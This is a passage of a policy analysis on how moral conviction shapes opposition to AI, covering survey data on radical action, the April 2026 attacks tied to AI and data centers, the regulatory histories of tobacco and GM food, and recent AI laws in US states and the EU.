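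Moral conviction only weakly predicted these intentions. People whose conviction was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher on radical action, less than a third of the increase for lawful activism. The 56 people above the midpoint for radical action averaged 5.28 out of 7 on moral conviction, compared with 4.83 for the others. But the groups overlapped heavily, and the vast majority of people with strong convictions rejected radical action.

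The strongest predictor of interest in radical action was a feeling that supporters of climate action had suffered more than its opponents. People drawn to radical action were also younger, less conscientious, less sure that humans cause climate change and warmer toward the other side. This profile is strange for climate radicals and may partly reflect careless answers, which distort results most when a view is rare, although Hornsey and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks. The survey was also poorly suited to detect what makes people more radical because so many answers were at the bottom of the scale.

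### The attacks of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a proposed data center, and left a note that read "no data centers" (The Soufan Center, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate*, 2026). Four days later, someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was unharmed. Police arrested a 20-year-old man (Dawn, *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, 2026), and federal prosecutors charged him that month.

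The note in Indianapolis identifies what the shooter opposed but not why. It could have come from someone with a moral objection to AI or from someone furious about noise and electricity bills.

The Soufan Center, which researches security and extremism, reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had a document, since seized by police, that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. His online history suggests that he was first interested in AI safety, then came to fear that AI threatened human existence, and eventually endorsed martyrdom for the cause. He also reportedly drew inspiration from the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive in 2024.

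If this account is right, his opposition was about consequences. He may also have had a strong moral conviction, but the case is a poor illustration of what absolute opposition does. If so, people who warn of catastrophe also can't assume that only those who find AI repugnant might turn violent.

The accused man had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and posted in its online forum. The group and many other organizations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack and from violent protest.

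The attacks cannot show what moral conviction does to most people who have it. If a fifth of American adults absolutely oppose some use of AI, that is more than 50 million people, and nearly all of them attacked nobody, even if both attackers were among them. To learn whether conviction makes violence more likely, researchers would need to compare how often people with and without it turn violent. Conviction might multiply the risk several times and still leave it tiny for any one person. But two attacks are enough to frighten other officials, so even very rare violence can affect politics.

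Online comments don't show how widely the public accepts attacks over AI, because people who post about an attack are not a representative sample. The Soufan Center found a small but growing number of violent posts about AI, and some messages of support for the attack on Altman's home. These posts may help police identify threats, but measuring public acceptance of such attacks would take a survey with a random sample, a precise description of the act, and checks for careless answers.

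Researchers of political violence see the attacks as part of a longer trend. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) argues that anti-technology extremism has grown quietly for about fifteen years and that AI has become one of its main targets. He cites sabotage in Germany and France, and an arrest in Rome. But he writes that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of such attacks, and that officials have often filed them under other causes, such as environmentalism. This makes it hard to tell how fast the violence is growing, or how much of the apparent rise is due to greater attention since the attack on Altman's home.

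Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, another scholar of political violence, suggests in *Beyond Misuse* that AI might provoke such violence by creating an "accountability gap", where an AI system contributes to a harmful decision and no identifiable person is responsible. For example, a woman denied a loan by software may find nobody who will explain or reverse the decision. Veilleux-Lepage also suggests that attackers may target local officials instead as executives improve their security. His theory is about social conditions, and he doesn't claim to predict which individuals will become violent.

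Both researchers warn against treating critics of AI as a security threat. Lubrano notes that most opposition to data centers has been peaceful, and argues that ignoring or repressing people's concerns could drive more of them to extremism. In an interview with The National (2026), he said that people harmed by progress have a right to help shape it. Veilleux-Lepage told the newspaper that regulation isn't a concession to extremists, and that technology executives have too often treated it as one.

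Giving opponents a hearing should work best when their objections are practical. The charity experiment suggests that it may not lead people with strong moral convictions to accept a decision they think is wrong. But people who still reject the decision may keep working through elections and lawful protest if they believe they can win next time.

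## What happened to regulation when tobacco and genetically modified food became moral issues?

AI laws are too new to show how moral conviction affects regulation over several decades, but smoking and genetically modified (GM) food have much longer histories. Many people came to see each as wrong, and governments restricted both. Lawmakers had overwhelming evidence that smoking was harmful, since cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them. They had very little evidence of harm from GM food, and scientific reviews have found the GM foods on sale as safe to eat as other food.

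### The first campaign against cigarettes

Americans moralized smoking twice, and the first attempt failed. In the late nineteenth century, religious and health reformers attacked tobacco as filthy, wasteful and bad for both character and body. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union was the first group to call for a ban on cigarettes. North Dakota passed one in 1895, and thirteen other states followed. By 1927, all fourteen had repealed their bans, according to *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 2000 report.

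The bans were easy to evade. Some shopkeepers charged extra for matches and gave the cigarettes away. Then, during the First World War, cigarettes became a comfort for soldiers, and the army put them in the daily ration. When Kansas debated repeal in 1927, supporters asked why cigarettes had been good enough for soldiers in France but not at home.

The reformers had blamed tobacco for ailments from insanity to cancer, and they were right about cancer. But they had little evidence, and their moralism made later, better evidence easier to dismiss. When the surgeon Alton Ochsner suggested in the 1930s and 1940s that smoking caused lung cancer, his colleagues discounted the idea because they knew him as "an anti-smoking enthusiast".

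### Strong evidence, weak rules

Studies published from 1950 onward linked smoking firmly to lung cancer. In 1962, Surgeon General Luther Terry set up a committee to review the research. So that nobody could dismiss its members as zealots, he excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question and let the industry's Tobacco Institute veto any candidate.

In its 1964 report, the committee found that the death rate from lung cancer was 1,000% higher among men who smoked cigarettes, according to the historian Allan Brandt. The country had 70 million regular smokers at the time.

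Congress responded feebly. In 1965, it required a weaker warning label on cigarette packs than the Federal Trade Commission had proposed, and until 1969 it barred the commission and the states from further restricting cigarette advertising. A ban on television and radio advertising took effect in 1971. In 1976, Congress stopped a new consumer safety agency from regulating cigarettes. From 1965, the share of adults who smoked fell by only about half a percentage point a year.

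Addiction and the industry's money explain much of this delay. But campaigners also had no answer to smokers who said the risk was theirs to take, and by the late 1970s they were struggling against that argument.

### Harm to bystanders

Anti-smoking campaigners used secondhand smoke to make a moral case against smoking. Most Americans think people may harm themselves if they choose, so evidence that smoking kills smokers gives them little reason to call it immoral. As Rozin (1997) points out, the belief that smoke harms other people does give them a reason.

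Restrictions on smoking in public spread before scientists had good evidence that secondhand smoke caused disease.

| Years | Evidence on secondhand smoke | Restrictions on smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1975 | A Surgeon General's report reviews its effects for the first time | Arizona passes the first statewide ban in public places (1973); ten states have some restriction by 1975 |
| 1981–1986 | A Japanese study finds more lung cancer among nonsmoking wives of smokers; two official US reviews find that the smoke harms nonsmokers | More than 30 states have restrictions by 1985 |
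| 1987–1992 | The Environmental Protection Agency puts the smoke in its most dangerous class of carcinogens | 44 states have restrictions by 1990; smoking ends on domestic flights |

Bayer and Colgrove (2002) write in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke* that activists in the 1970s sought far-reaching bans based on "suggestive and incomplete evidence". The activists worried about bystanders, but they also wanted to make smoking less acceptable so that fewer people would smoke. Bayer and Colgrove argue that American hostility to paternalism left the activists little choice but to focus on bystanders, because voters would accept a law that protected nonsmokers more readily than one that protected smokers from themselves.

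Later research largely vindicated the activists on indoor smoke, though they could not have known in 1973 that it would. The harm to bystanders was small compared with the harm to smokers. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among nonsmokers, less than 1% of the 337,000 deaths a year from smoking-related disease in the mid-1980s. That estimate leaves out the other diseases secondhand smoke causes, but bystanders, the victims who did most to change the law, were still a small minority of the people tobacco killed.

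### Did condemnation drive the rules or follow them?

In 1999, Paul Rozin and Leher Singh published a survey of how far American college students, their parents and their grandparents had moralized smoking. People who saw smoking as immoral also tended to find it disgusting, and their condemnation was more closely tied to disgust than to beliefs about health. Skitka and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that Americans came to moralize smoking. But Rozin and Singh questioned all three generations at about the same time, so they could not observe the change directly or tell whether it came before smoking laws.

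Perceived harm, like disgust, may lead people to moralize a behavior. *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, published by Psychology in Action, reports a series of studies in which perceived harm was a powerful reason for people to moralize health behaviors. Smoking involves both, since the smoke harms bystanders and smells bad.

Studies of state laws give better evidence on whether public opinion or the law changed first. The political scientist Julianna Pacheco tracked public opinion alongside the spread of state smoking bans. People who lived near a state with a ban were more likely to support one, and their own politicians eventually responded, according to the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012). In this account, opinion within each state changed before its law did, partly because a neighboring state already had a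 ban.

Attitudes also hardened after the laws passed. In *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, Pacheco (2013) used the fact that states banned smoking in restaurants at different times to study how the bans affected attitudes. Once a ban was in force, people felt more antipathy toward smokers and considered secondhand smoke more harmful. People who had lived with a ban for a long time were also more willing to support further restrictions.

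Support for smoke-free restaurants in France rose even among smokers, from 52.8% before the national law to 77.4% about a year after it and 87.9% after about five years, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France’s Indoor Smoke-Free Law*. The survey had no comparison country, so it can't separate the law's effect from a trend that might have continued anyway. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a 2023 review, found a less consistent pattern for places such as playgrounds and campuses. Of twelve studies that measured support before and after a policy, six found a significant rise and six found no significant change.

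Some governments deliberately changed attitudes before they changed the law. California ran advertisements in which bar workers described breathing customers' smoke, and then passed the world's first smoke-free bar law in the late 1990s, according to UC San Diego. Researchers there analyzed answers from 1.5 million Americans between 1992 and 2022 and found that support for restrictions grew steadily. States with more support had fewer smokers. Support may have reduced smoking, but having fewer smokers could also have raised support, because smokers are the people most likely to object to a ban.

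Condemnation and regulation reinforced each other, but evidence of harm to smokers came before either. Then a minority of activists pressed for early bans on smoking, the bans made smoking rarer and less respectable, and the shrinking group of smokers found it harder to defend themselves. The Surgeon General's review concludes that the modern campaign contained some moral zealotry but rested mainly on medical research, which gave it a more secure footing than the campaign of the 1890s. The Surgeon General led much of the modern campaign and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the fate of the earlier campaign's bans supports it.

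The modern campaigners also condemned tobacco companies more than they condemned smokers. Their cause was not tied to either party. Republican and Democratic senators both sponsored restrictions, while Presidents Johnson and Carter, both Democrats, did little to help. A voter could therefore support a smoking ban without feeling she had joined the other party.

### From lawsuits to generational bans

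Forty-six states settled with the largest tobacco companies in 1998. The states had sued mainly on practical grounds, to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, but they also accused the companies of deceiving the public and marketing to children. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and to publish internal documents. They raised cigarette prices to cover the cost, and the higher prices discouraged smoking.

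Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the 1964 report. The agency can regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes, but Congress forbade it to ban them outright. Much of the decline in smoking had already happened by then. Smoking fell from 42% of American adults in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which credits taxes, price increases, smoking bans, public education and changing social attitudes. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of stigma from that of price.

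A few governments have since gone further. From January 1, 2027, British retailers will commit an offense if they sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, however old the buyer is, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). Partridge (2026), in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, quotes a supporter who hopes to protect young people "from ever becoming addicted to this lethal product". New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before the sales ban took effect.

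A generational ban resembles what an absolute opponent of tobacco would want, because it ends legal sales to some adults regardless of their preferences. But supporters can defend it without an absolute principle, by citing the death toll and the fact that most smokers become addicted before they are adults.

### Were regulators too hard on safer products?

Burning tobacco causes most of the harm from smoking, and smokers can get nicotine without burning anything. Critics argue that regulators came to oppose nicotine itself and kept smokers from switching to products much less likely to kill them.

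The dispute is older than vaping. In a talk, Reason (1998) defended the work of Brad Rodu, who had advised smokers to quit tobacco or, failing that, to switch to smokeless tobacco. Rodu estimated that if all 46 million American smokers switched, at most 6,000 a year would die of oral cancer, whereas cigarettes were then killing about 400,000 Americans a year. If he was even roughly right, a health official who discouraged switching would have put many lives at risk.

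Some laws do seem inconsistent with the relative risks of tobacco products. Britain has banned snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, since 1992, but adults there can still buy cigarettes. Sweden is exempt from a similar European Union (EU) ban, and its smoking rate is among the lowest in Europe. In the United States, cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market, while newer products, including e-cigarettes, need FDA authorization. A company can therefore find it easier to keep selling an old cigarette than to introduce a safer product.

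Several researchers also say that activists punished dissent. Siegel had testified for workplace smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he writes that when he criticized antismoking groups for exaggerating the effects of brief exposure to smoke, colleagues called him a traitor and an online forum for tobacco policy expelled him. Phillips (2007) writes in *Warning* that he invited papers on political threats to epidemiology, expecting complaints about industry and government, but all the submissions concerned antitobacco activists. These accounts come from a few aggrieved people, so they can't show how common such treatment was, but they fit the experiments in which moral conviction made people less receptive to unwelcome evidence.

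Outdoor smoking bans are another example. By 2013, more than 840 American parks and 150 beaches had them, although smoke disperses quickly in open air. Time's *Viewpoint* describes research by Ronald Bayer and Kathleen Bachynski, who support tobacco control, and accuses campaigners of shaping the science to suit a moral goal.

Defenders of strict rules have good reasons that don't depend on moral hostility. Tobacco companies had sold "safer" products before. Filter cigarettes rose from under 1% of the American market in 1952 to 73% in 1968, largely because smokers hoped they were healthier. In 1958, Consumers Union found no evidence that filters reduced the risk of cancer. An official who remembered this would want proof before letting a company advertise a product as less harmful.

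The other reason to restrict e-cigarettes is to protect children. In 2019, more than a quarter of American high-school students vaped. John Pierce, a researcher at UC San Diego, says the tobacco industry has recruited a new generation of teenagers into vaping and nicotine addiction, with unknown long-term effects. An e-cigarette can help a 50-year-old smoker quit and still harm a 15-year-old who would never have smoked. A regulator who restricts e-cigarettes may be weighing that benefit against that harm rather than expressing disgust.

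Current British law treats vapes less strictly than cigarettes. Everyone can buy vapes at 18, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026). But the generational ban covers heated tobacco, which users warm without burning, just as it covers cigarettes. Gibraltar's version also bans disposable vapes and nicotine pouches, according to GBC's *Disposable vapes and nicotine pouches banned* (2026).

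Moral hostility probably contributed to the harshest of these rules. It plausibly explains why snus was banned while cigarettes remain on sale, though the industry's record and the wish to keep a new product from children explain some of that too. Concern about children seems enough to explain the rules on vapes. *Trends in social norms toward cigarette smoking and e-cigarette use* (Vu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that American teenagers' disapproval of cigarettes grew after 2015, while their attitudes toward e-cigarettes varied more.

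### Europe stops approving GM crops

GM food reached Europe soon after a food safety scandal. In March 1996, the British government admitted that beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably given people a fatal brain illness, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Large shipments of American soybeans containing GM varieties arrived that autumn. Officials said these were safe too, but many shoppers did not believe them.

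The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. National governments declined to let applications through, although no law had ordered a halt. In June 1999, five of them announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and on tracing GM ingredients.

The surveys described earlier found that most European opponents of GM food now say no benefit would change their minds, but this doesn't show that moral conviction caused the halt. Distrust of food regulators, supermarkets' fear of losing customers, and farmers' wish to keep out American competitors also pushed governments toward it. A halt satisfied every objection, so no government had to decide which one it was answering.

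### Regulating the method

The EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms, which replaced a 1990 law, made legal duties depend on how a breeder produced a plant. An organism counts as genetically modified if its genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally". Its developer must submit a risk assessment and obtain authorization before anyone can sell or grow it.

The directive exempts plants that breeders produce by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, an older method that causes many random mutations. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that newer gene-editing methods do not qualify for the exemption. After the ruling, a breeder could still sell wheat with unknown mutations from radiation much like any other wheat, but she needed authorization for a GM organism if she made one of the same mutations precisely with CRISPR.

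In 2001, legislators could reasonably defend this line, because farmers had grown crops bred with radiation for decades without evident harm and genetic engineering had no comparable record. By 2016 it had one. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research that year and concluded that GM foods were as safe to eat as conventional ones. The review also found problems with some GM crops, such as weeds that had evolved resistance to the herbicide farmers sprayed on them. Those problems depend on what a crop does and how farmers use it, so a conventionally bred crop that tolerates the same herbicide can also cause them.

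A law based on measured risk would therefore have regulated plants according to their traits. The directive instead required a case-by-case risk assessment for every plant made by certain methods and for hardly any made by others.

### The trade ruling and national opt-outs

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require health restrictions on imports to be based on a scientific risk assessment. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approving GM products between 1999 and 2003, and that bans in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the 2001 directive in force.

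The ruling changed little on European farms. Several countries kept their bans, and the EU went on approving GM crops for import while authorizing almost none for planting. Farmers in the EU now grow one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe's livestock eat millions of tons of imported GM soy. Fear for consumers' health is unlikely to have determined these rules, because they are much stricter about growing GM crops than about feeding them to animals that people eat. Concern for wildlife might explain some of the difference, since some risks to wildlife arise only where a crop grows.

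In 2015, the EU began letting each country ban the cultivation of an approved genetically modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions in other countries opted out.

A government whose voters think GM crops are wrong could now ban them without pretending that they were dangerous. This arguably protected the EU's scientific assessments, because ministers had less need to dispute them. But good evidence of safety could no longer end a ban. The arrangement worked only because growing maize has largely local effects, so Spain could grow the GM crop while France refused it.

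### Labels in the United States

American regulators treated most GM foods like other foods. Opponents mainly sought labels, because these would let people avoid the food without a ban. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014. Food companies feared that each state would set its own rules and asked Congress to intervene.

In 2016, Congress overrode the state laws and created a national standard, which became mandatory in 2022. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" food, but they may use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone instead of plain words. The Department of Agriculture also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Many opponents saw the standard as a way to hide the information.

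Vermont's labels appeared briefly before the national law replaced them. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after the labels appeared, opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. This is limited evidence, from one state over a short period, but it goes against the fear that a warning inevitably increases opposition. Shoppers may have felt less anxious about GM food once they could choose to avoid it.

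### Gene editing gets a lighter law

On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which covers plants made with new genomic techniques, mostly gene editing. It entered into force in July and will apply from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the 2001 rules cover these plants.

The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive changes fall into Category 2 and will still need a risk assessment and authorization. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't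 enter Category 1, however small the genetic change.

Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes this as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them. The new test is closer to measured risk than the 2001 test, but it still compares a plant with what conventional breeding could produce. That comparison doesn't establish safety, because potatoes can be poisonous without any genetic engineering. Only the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants concerns what a plant does in the field, and it too applies only to gene-edited plants.

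The biotech industry has failed to roll back restrictions on existing GM crops and has won looser rules only for new ones, first in the UK and then in the EU, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*, a newsletter by opponents of the technology. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), which favors the EU reform, lists further limits to it, including rules for organic farming, unresolved concerns over patents, and the lack of any similar route for gene-edited animals and microorganisms.

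Legislators seem to have loosened the law by placing a new technology outside the category people objected to, without having to persuade anyone that GM food was acceptable. Even so, the lighter rules will only start to apply 16 years after CRISPR was scientifically described in 2012.

### Research and small firms

Approval costs burden small developers most, because a university or start-up must produce much the same safety file as a multinational. An industry survey in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. The companies surveyed had an interest in reporting high figures, and the total covered several large markets, not just Europe. But even at a fraction of that cost, a laboratory with a budget of $2 million could not have brought a disease-resistant vegetable to market.

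The rules also affected where companies did research. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe, citing a lack of acceptance there. The seed company KWS writes in *Genome editing* that GM status "severely limited" the practical use of gene-edited plants. It also objects that the traits Parliament excluded from Category 1 bring farmers elsewhere major productivity gains.

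Many opponents of GM food dislike the power of large seed companies, and expensive approvals may have increased that power by keeping out smaller rivals. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the American seed industry also became highly concentrated under lighter rules, through patents and mergers. European legislators evidently share the concern about corporate power. They allowed patents on gene-edited plants but added safeguards against market concentration and kept farmers' right to save seed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

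Opposition to genetically modified food may have harmed poor countries the most. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to reduce vitamin A deficiency, first appeared around 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers to grow in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued. Technical problems caused some of the delay, so nobody can say how many children an earlier approval would have saved from blindness.

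### Five comparisons

| | Tobacco | GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Very strong for smokers, and good for bystanders indoors | Little for approved foods; some for farming practices |
| Who was harmed | Mainly users, many of them addicted as teenagers; also bystanders | No known victims from eating it; some farmers and wildlife |
| Substitutes | Other forms of nicotine, though regulators restricted some | Conventional food, at little extra cost to shoppers |
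| What the rules targeted | At first advertising and exposure to smoke; later, sales of the product itself | In Europe, a set of breeding methods |
| Later loosening | Early moral bans repealed; most modern rules kept or tightened | Looser for gene editing; older crops still restricted |

The early cigarette bans and Europe's GM rules were both moral rules with weak evidence behind them, but the bans collapsed while the GM rules have lasted a quarter of a century. The availability of substitutes may explain the difference. Smokers in Kansas in 1910 missed cigarettes every day, so they evaded the ban and later voted to repeal it, whereas shoppers in France who could not buy GM tomatoes could buy other tomatoes.

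In this respect AI is more like cigarettes than genetically modified food, because many people use it regularly and might resist a ban. But smokers became easier to condemn as their numbers fell, whereas the number of AI users is rising. Testing rules would affect users little, so they might avoid the resistance that ended the early cigarette laws.

Like tobacco, AI could also harm people who don't use it. A person who never uses a chatbot could die in an epidemic that someone else engineered with an AI model, much as a waiter who never smoked could get lung cancer from his customers' smoke. If voters respond to harm to bystanders as they did in the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners may win more support by describing these bystanders than by warning users about the risks to themselves. The state lawsuits against OpenAI also resemble the tobacco suits, since both concern deception and children.

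The evidence for the worst harms from AI looks more like the evidence on GM food in 1998, when people argued about what might happen. But researchers have reached a consensus on GM food and not on frontier AI. Legislators also face the choice Europe faced in 2001. They can regulate a model by how its developer made it, for instance by the computing power used in training, or by what it can do. Computing power is easier to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, just as a breeding method is easier to identify than an ecological risk. But a threshold based on computing power could become as outdated as the 2001 directive if developers learn to build dangerous models with less of it.

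Governments did not think their national defense depended on outdoing their enemies in tobacco or genetically modified food. General Pershing reportedly said that he needed tobacco as much as bullets to win the First World War, and the army's demand for cigarettes did help end the state bans. But a government that expects frontier AI to decide future wars has a much stronger motive to exempt its own projects from safety rules, or to resist the rules entirely.

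Other countries' choices also matter more for AI than for tobacco or GM food. If Britain stops selling tobacco to young people, their health benefits even if France does nothing, and a French ban on GM maize keeps the crop out of French fields even though Spain grows it. A country that restricts frontier AI can prevent accidents in its own laboratories, but someone could still use a model trained abroad to attack its hospitals or power grid. National opt-outs, which let European countries disagree about maize, would be little help against a danger that crosses borders. Governments would also worry that rivals were gaining an advantage while their own companies waited for licenses.

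Tobacco regulators also had time, though many smokers died in the meantime. Researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers because millions of people had already smoked for decades, and Congress then took another 45 years to give the FDA authority over tobacco. Nobody can collect such statistics on an AI catastrophe that has not happened, and frontier AI changes considerably within a year.

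## Which AI rules has public opposition produced so far?

Public opposition has mostly produced limits on data centers. It also contributed to rules on chatbots for children, and in 2025 it helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. But researchers, advocacy groups and a few interested legislators drafted most laws on catastrophic harm, often with support from AI companies, while few voters were paying attention.

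A law's popularity doesn't show that the public caused it. Because 86% of Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies, almost any safety law will match public opinion, even one that nobody outside the legislature asked for. A rule is better evidence of public pressure if voters adopted it themselves or officials adopted it after highly visible protests.

### Data centers

In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide pause on data centers. The order blocks large new centers for up to a year to protect the environment and the power grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted on her own, Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*.

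Public pressure probably led to New York's data center moratorium. *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026) reports that opponents had been vocal at local meetings and in state capitols across the country. Governor Hochul and the legislators were all up for election that November.

Elsewhere, voters imposed limits themselves. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, all but one of them against the data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

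The count of 40 includes restrictions and temporary pauses as well as bans, and some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. Trapnell names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans and four that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. The count leaves out limits that town councils adopted without a vote of residents.

The 41 results also don't represent national opinion, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. But opposition in Ohio extended well beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

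The campaigns were mostly about practical harms. Voters cited energy bills, land use and local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) also lists pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years.

Some opponents also objected on grounds of fairness. In Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), a Texas organizer says that rural voters saw the same politicians closing their schools and giving billions to data centers. This argument is moral, but the opposition it supports is practical, because ending the tax breaks and funding the schools would resolve the complaint.

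Voters who oppose data centers may have reasons beyond the ones they state. Someone who thinks AI is morally wrong can vote against a data center and cite her electricity bill when a reporter asks why, and nobody measured moral conviction among these voters. Limits on data centers could affect catastrophic risk only by reducing the computing power available to developers, who can often build elsewhere.

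### Therapists and companions

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for paperwork and some other support, but a chatbot can't counsel patients by itself, however well it performs in trials. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

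Legislators, however, defended the ban with arguments about harm and licensing rather than on Daniel's grounds. The act's stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers, and its House sponsor, Bob Morgan, spoke of horror stories about chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. Utah had the same concerns that year but allowed mental-health chatbots if companies tell users they are talking to a machine and protect their data.

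The campaign for rules on companion chatbots was more openly moral. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the companion isn't human. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for the law alongside its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, who accused the industry of profiting from children's attention at the expense of their real relationships.

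Moral pressure helped produce SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed. But he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that this bill would amount to a total ban for minors.

Public pressure played a part in California, but it came mainly from a few bereaved parents and children's groups rather than a mass movement. Legislators could see who had been hurt and which company had made the product. Neither the therapy ban nor the companion law restricts how a developer trains or secures a frontier model, so they have little direct effect on catastrophic risk.

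### State safety laws

California's SB 53 followed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He also asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of both bills, used their June 2025 report to revise SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about such risks. Wiener and Newsom presented the law as a way to protect the public without hurting innovation.

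New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar aims. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It adds the nation's first requirement for annual independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to meet the audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

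Illinois is the best documented of the three. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the bill. Leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

The sponsors' arguments were mostly practical. Representative Daniel Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards. He also cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, and a cyberattack on a water utility. Pritzker made a more moral argument when he accused the industry's allies of evading accountability and pushing costs onto ordinary people. But nobody at the signing argued that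 building frontier AI was wrong in itself.

Such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of public demand. Legislators may have known that voters like AI regulation, but they also had little reason to oppose a bill endorsed by two of the main companies it would bind. The industry group TechNet did object to the audits, arguing that there were no national standards for auditors to apply.

California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Another new law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Few voters are likely to have heard of these technical measures.

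### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the public reaction to chatbots can't have prompted it. An expert group had already advised the Commission on AI ethics. After ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous, legislators added rules for them during the negotiations, and the act became law in 2024.

The EU's AI Act bans some practices on explicitly moral grounds, including government "social scoring" of citizens and most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. Its stated reason is that these practices contradict EU values, including human dignity and freedom. An official can't approve social scoring even if a company shows that it is efficient. The bans resemble absolute opposition in this respect, although some have exceptions.

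The rules on catastrophic risk are more practical. Since August 2025, they have required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

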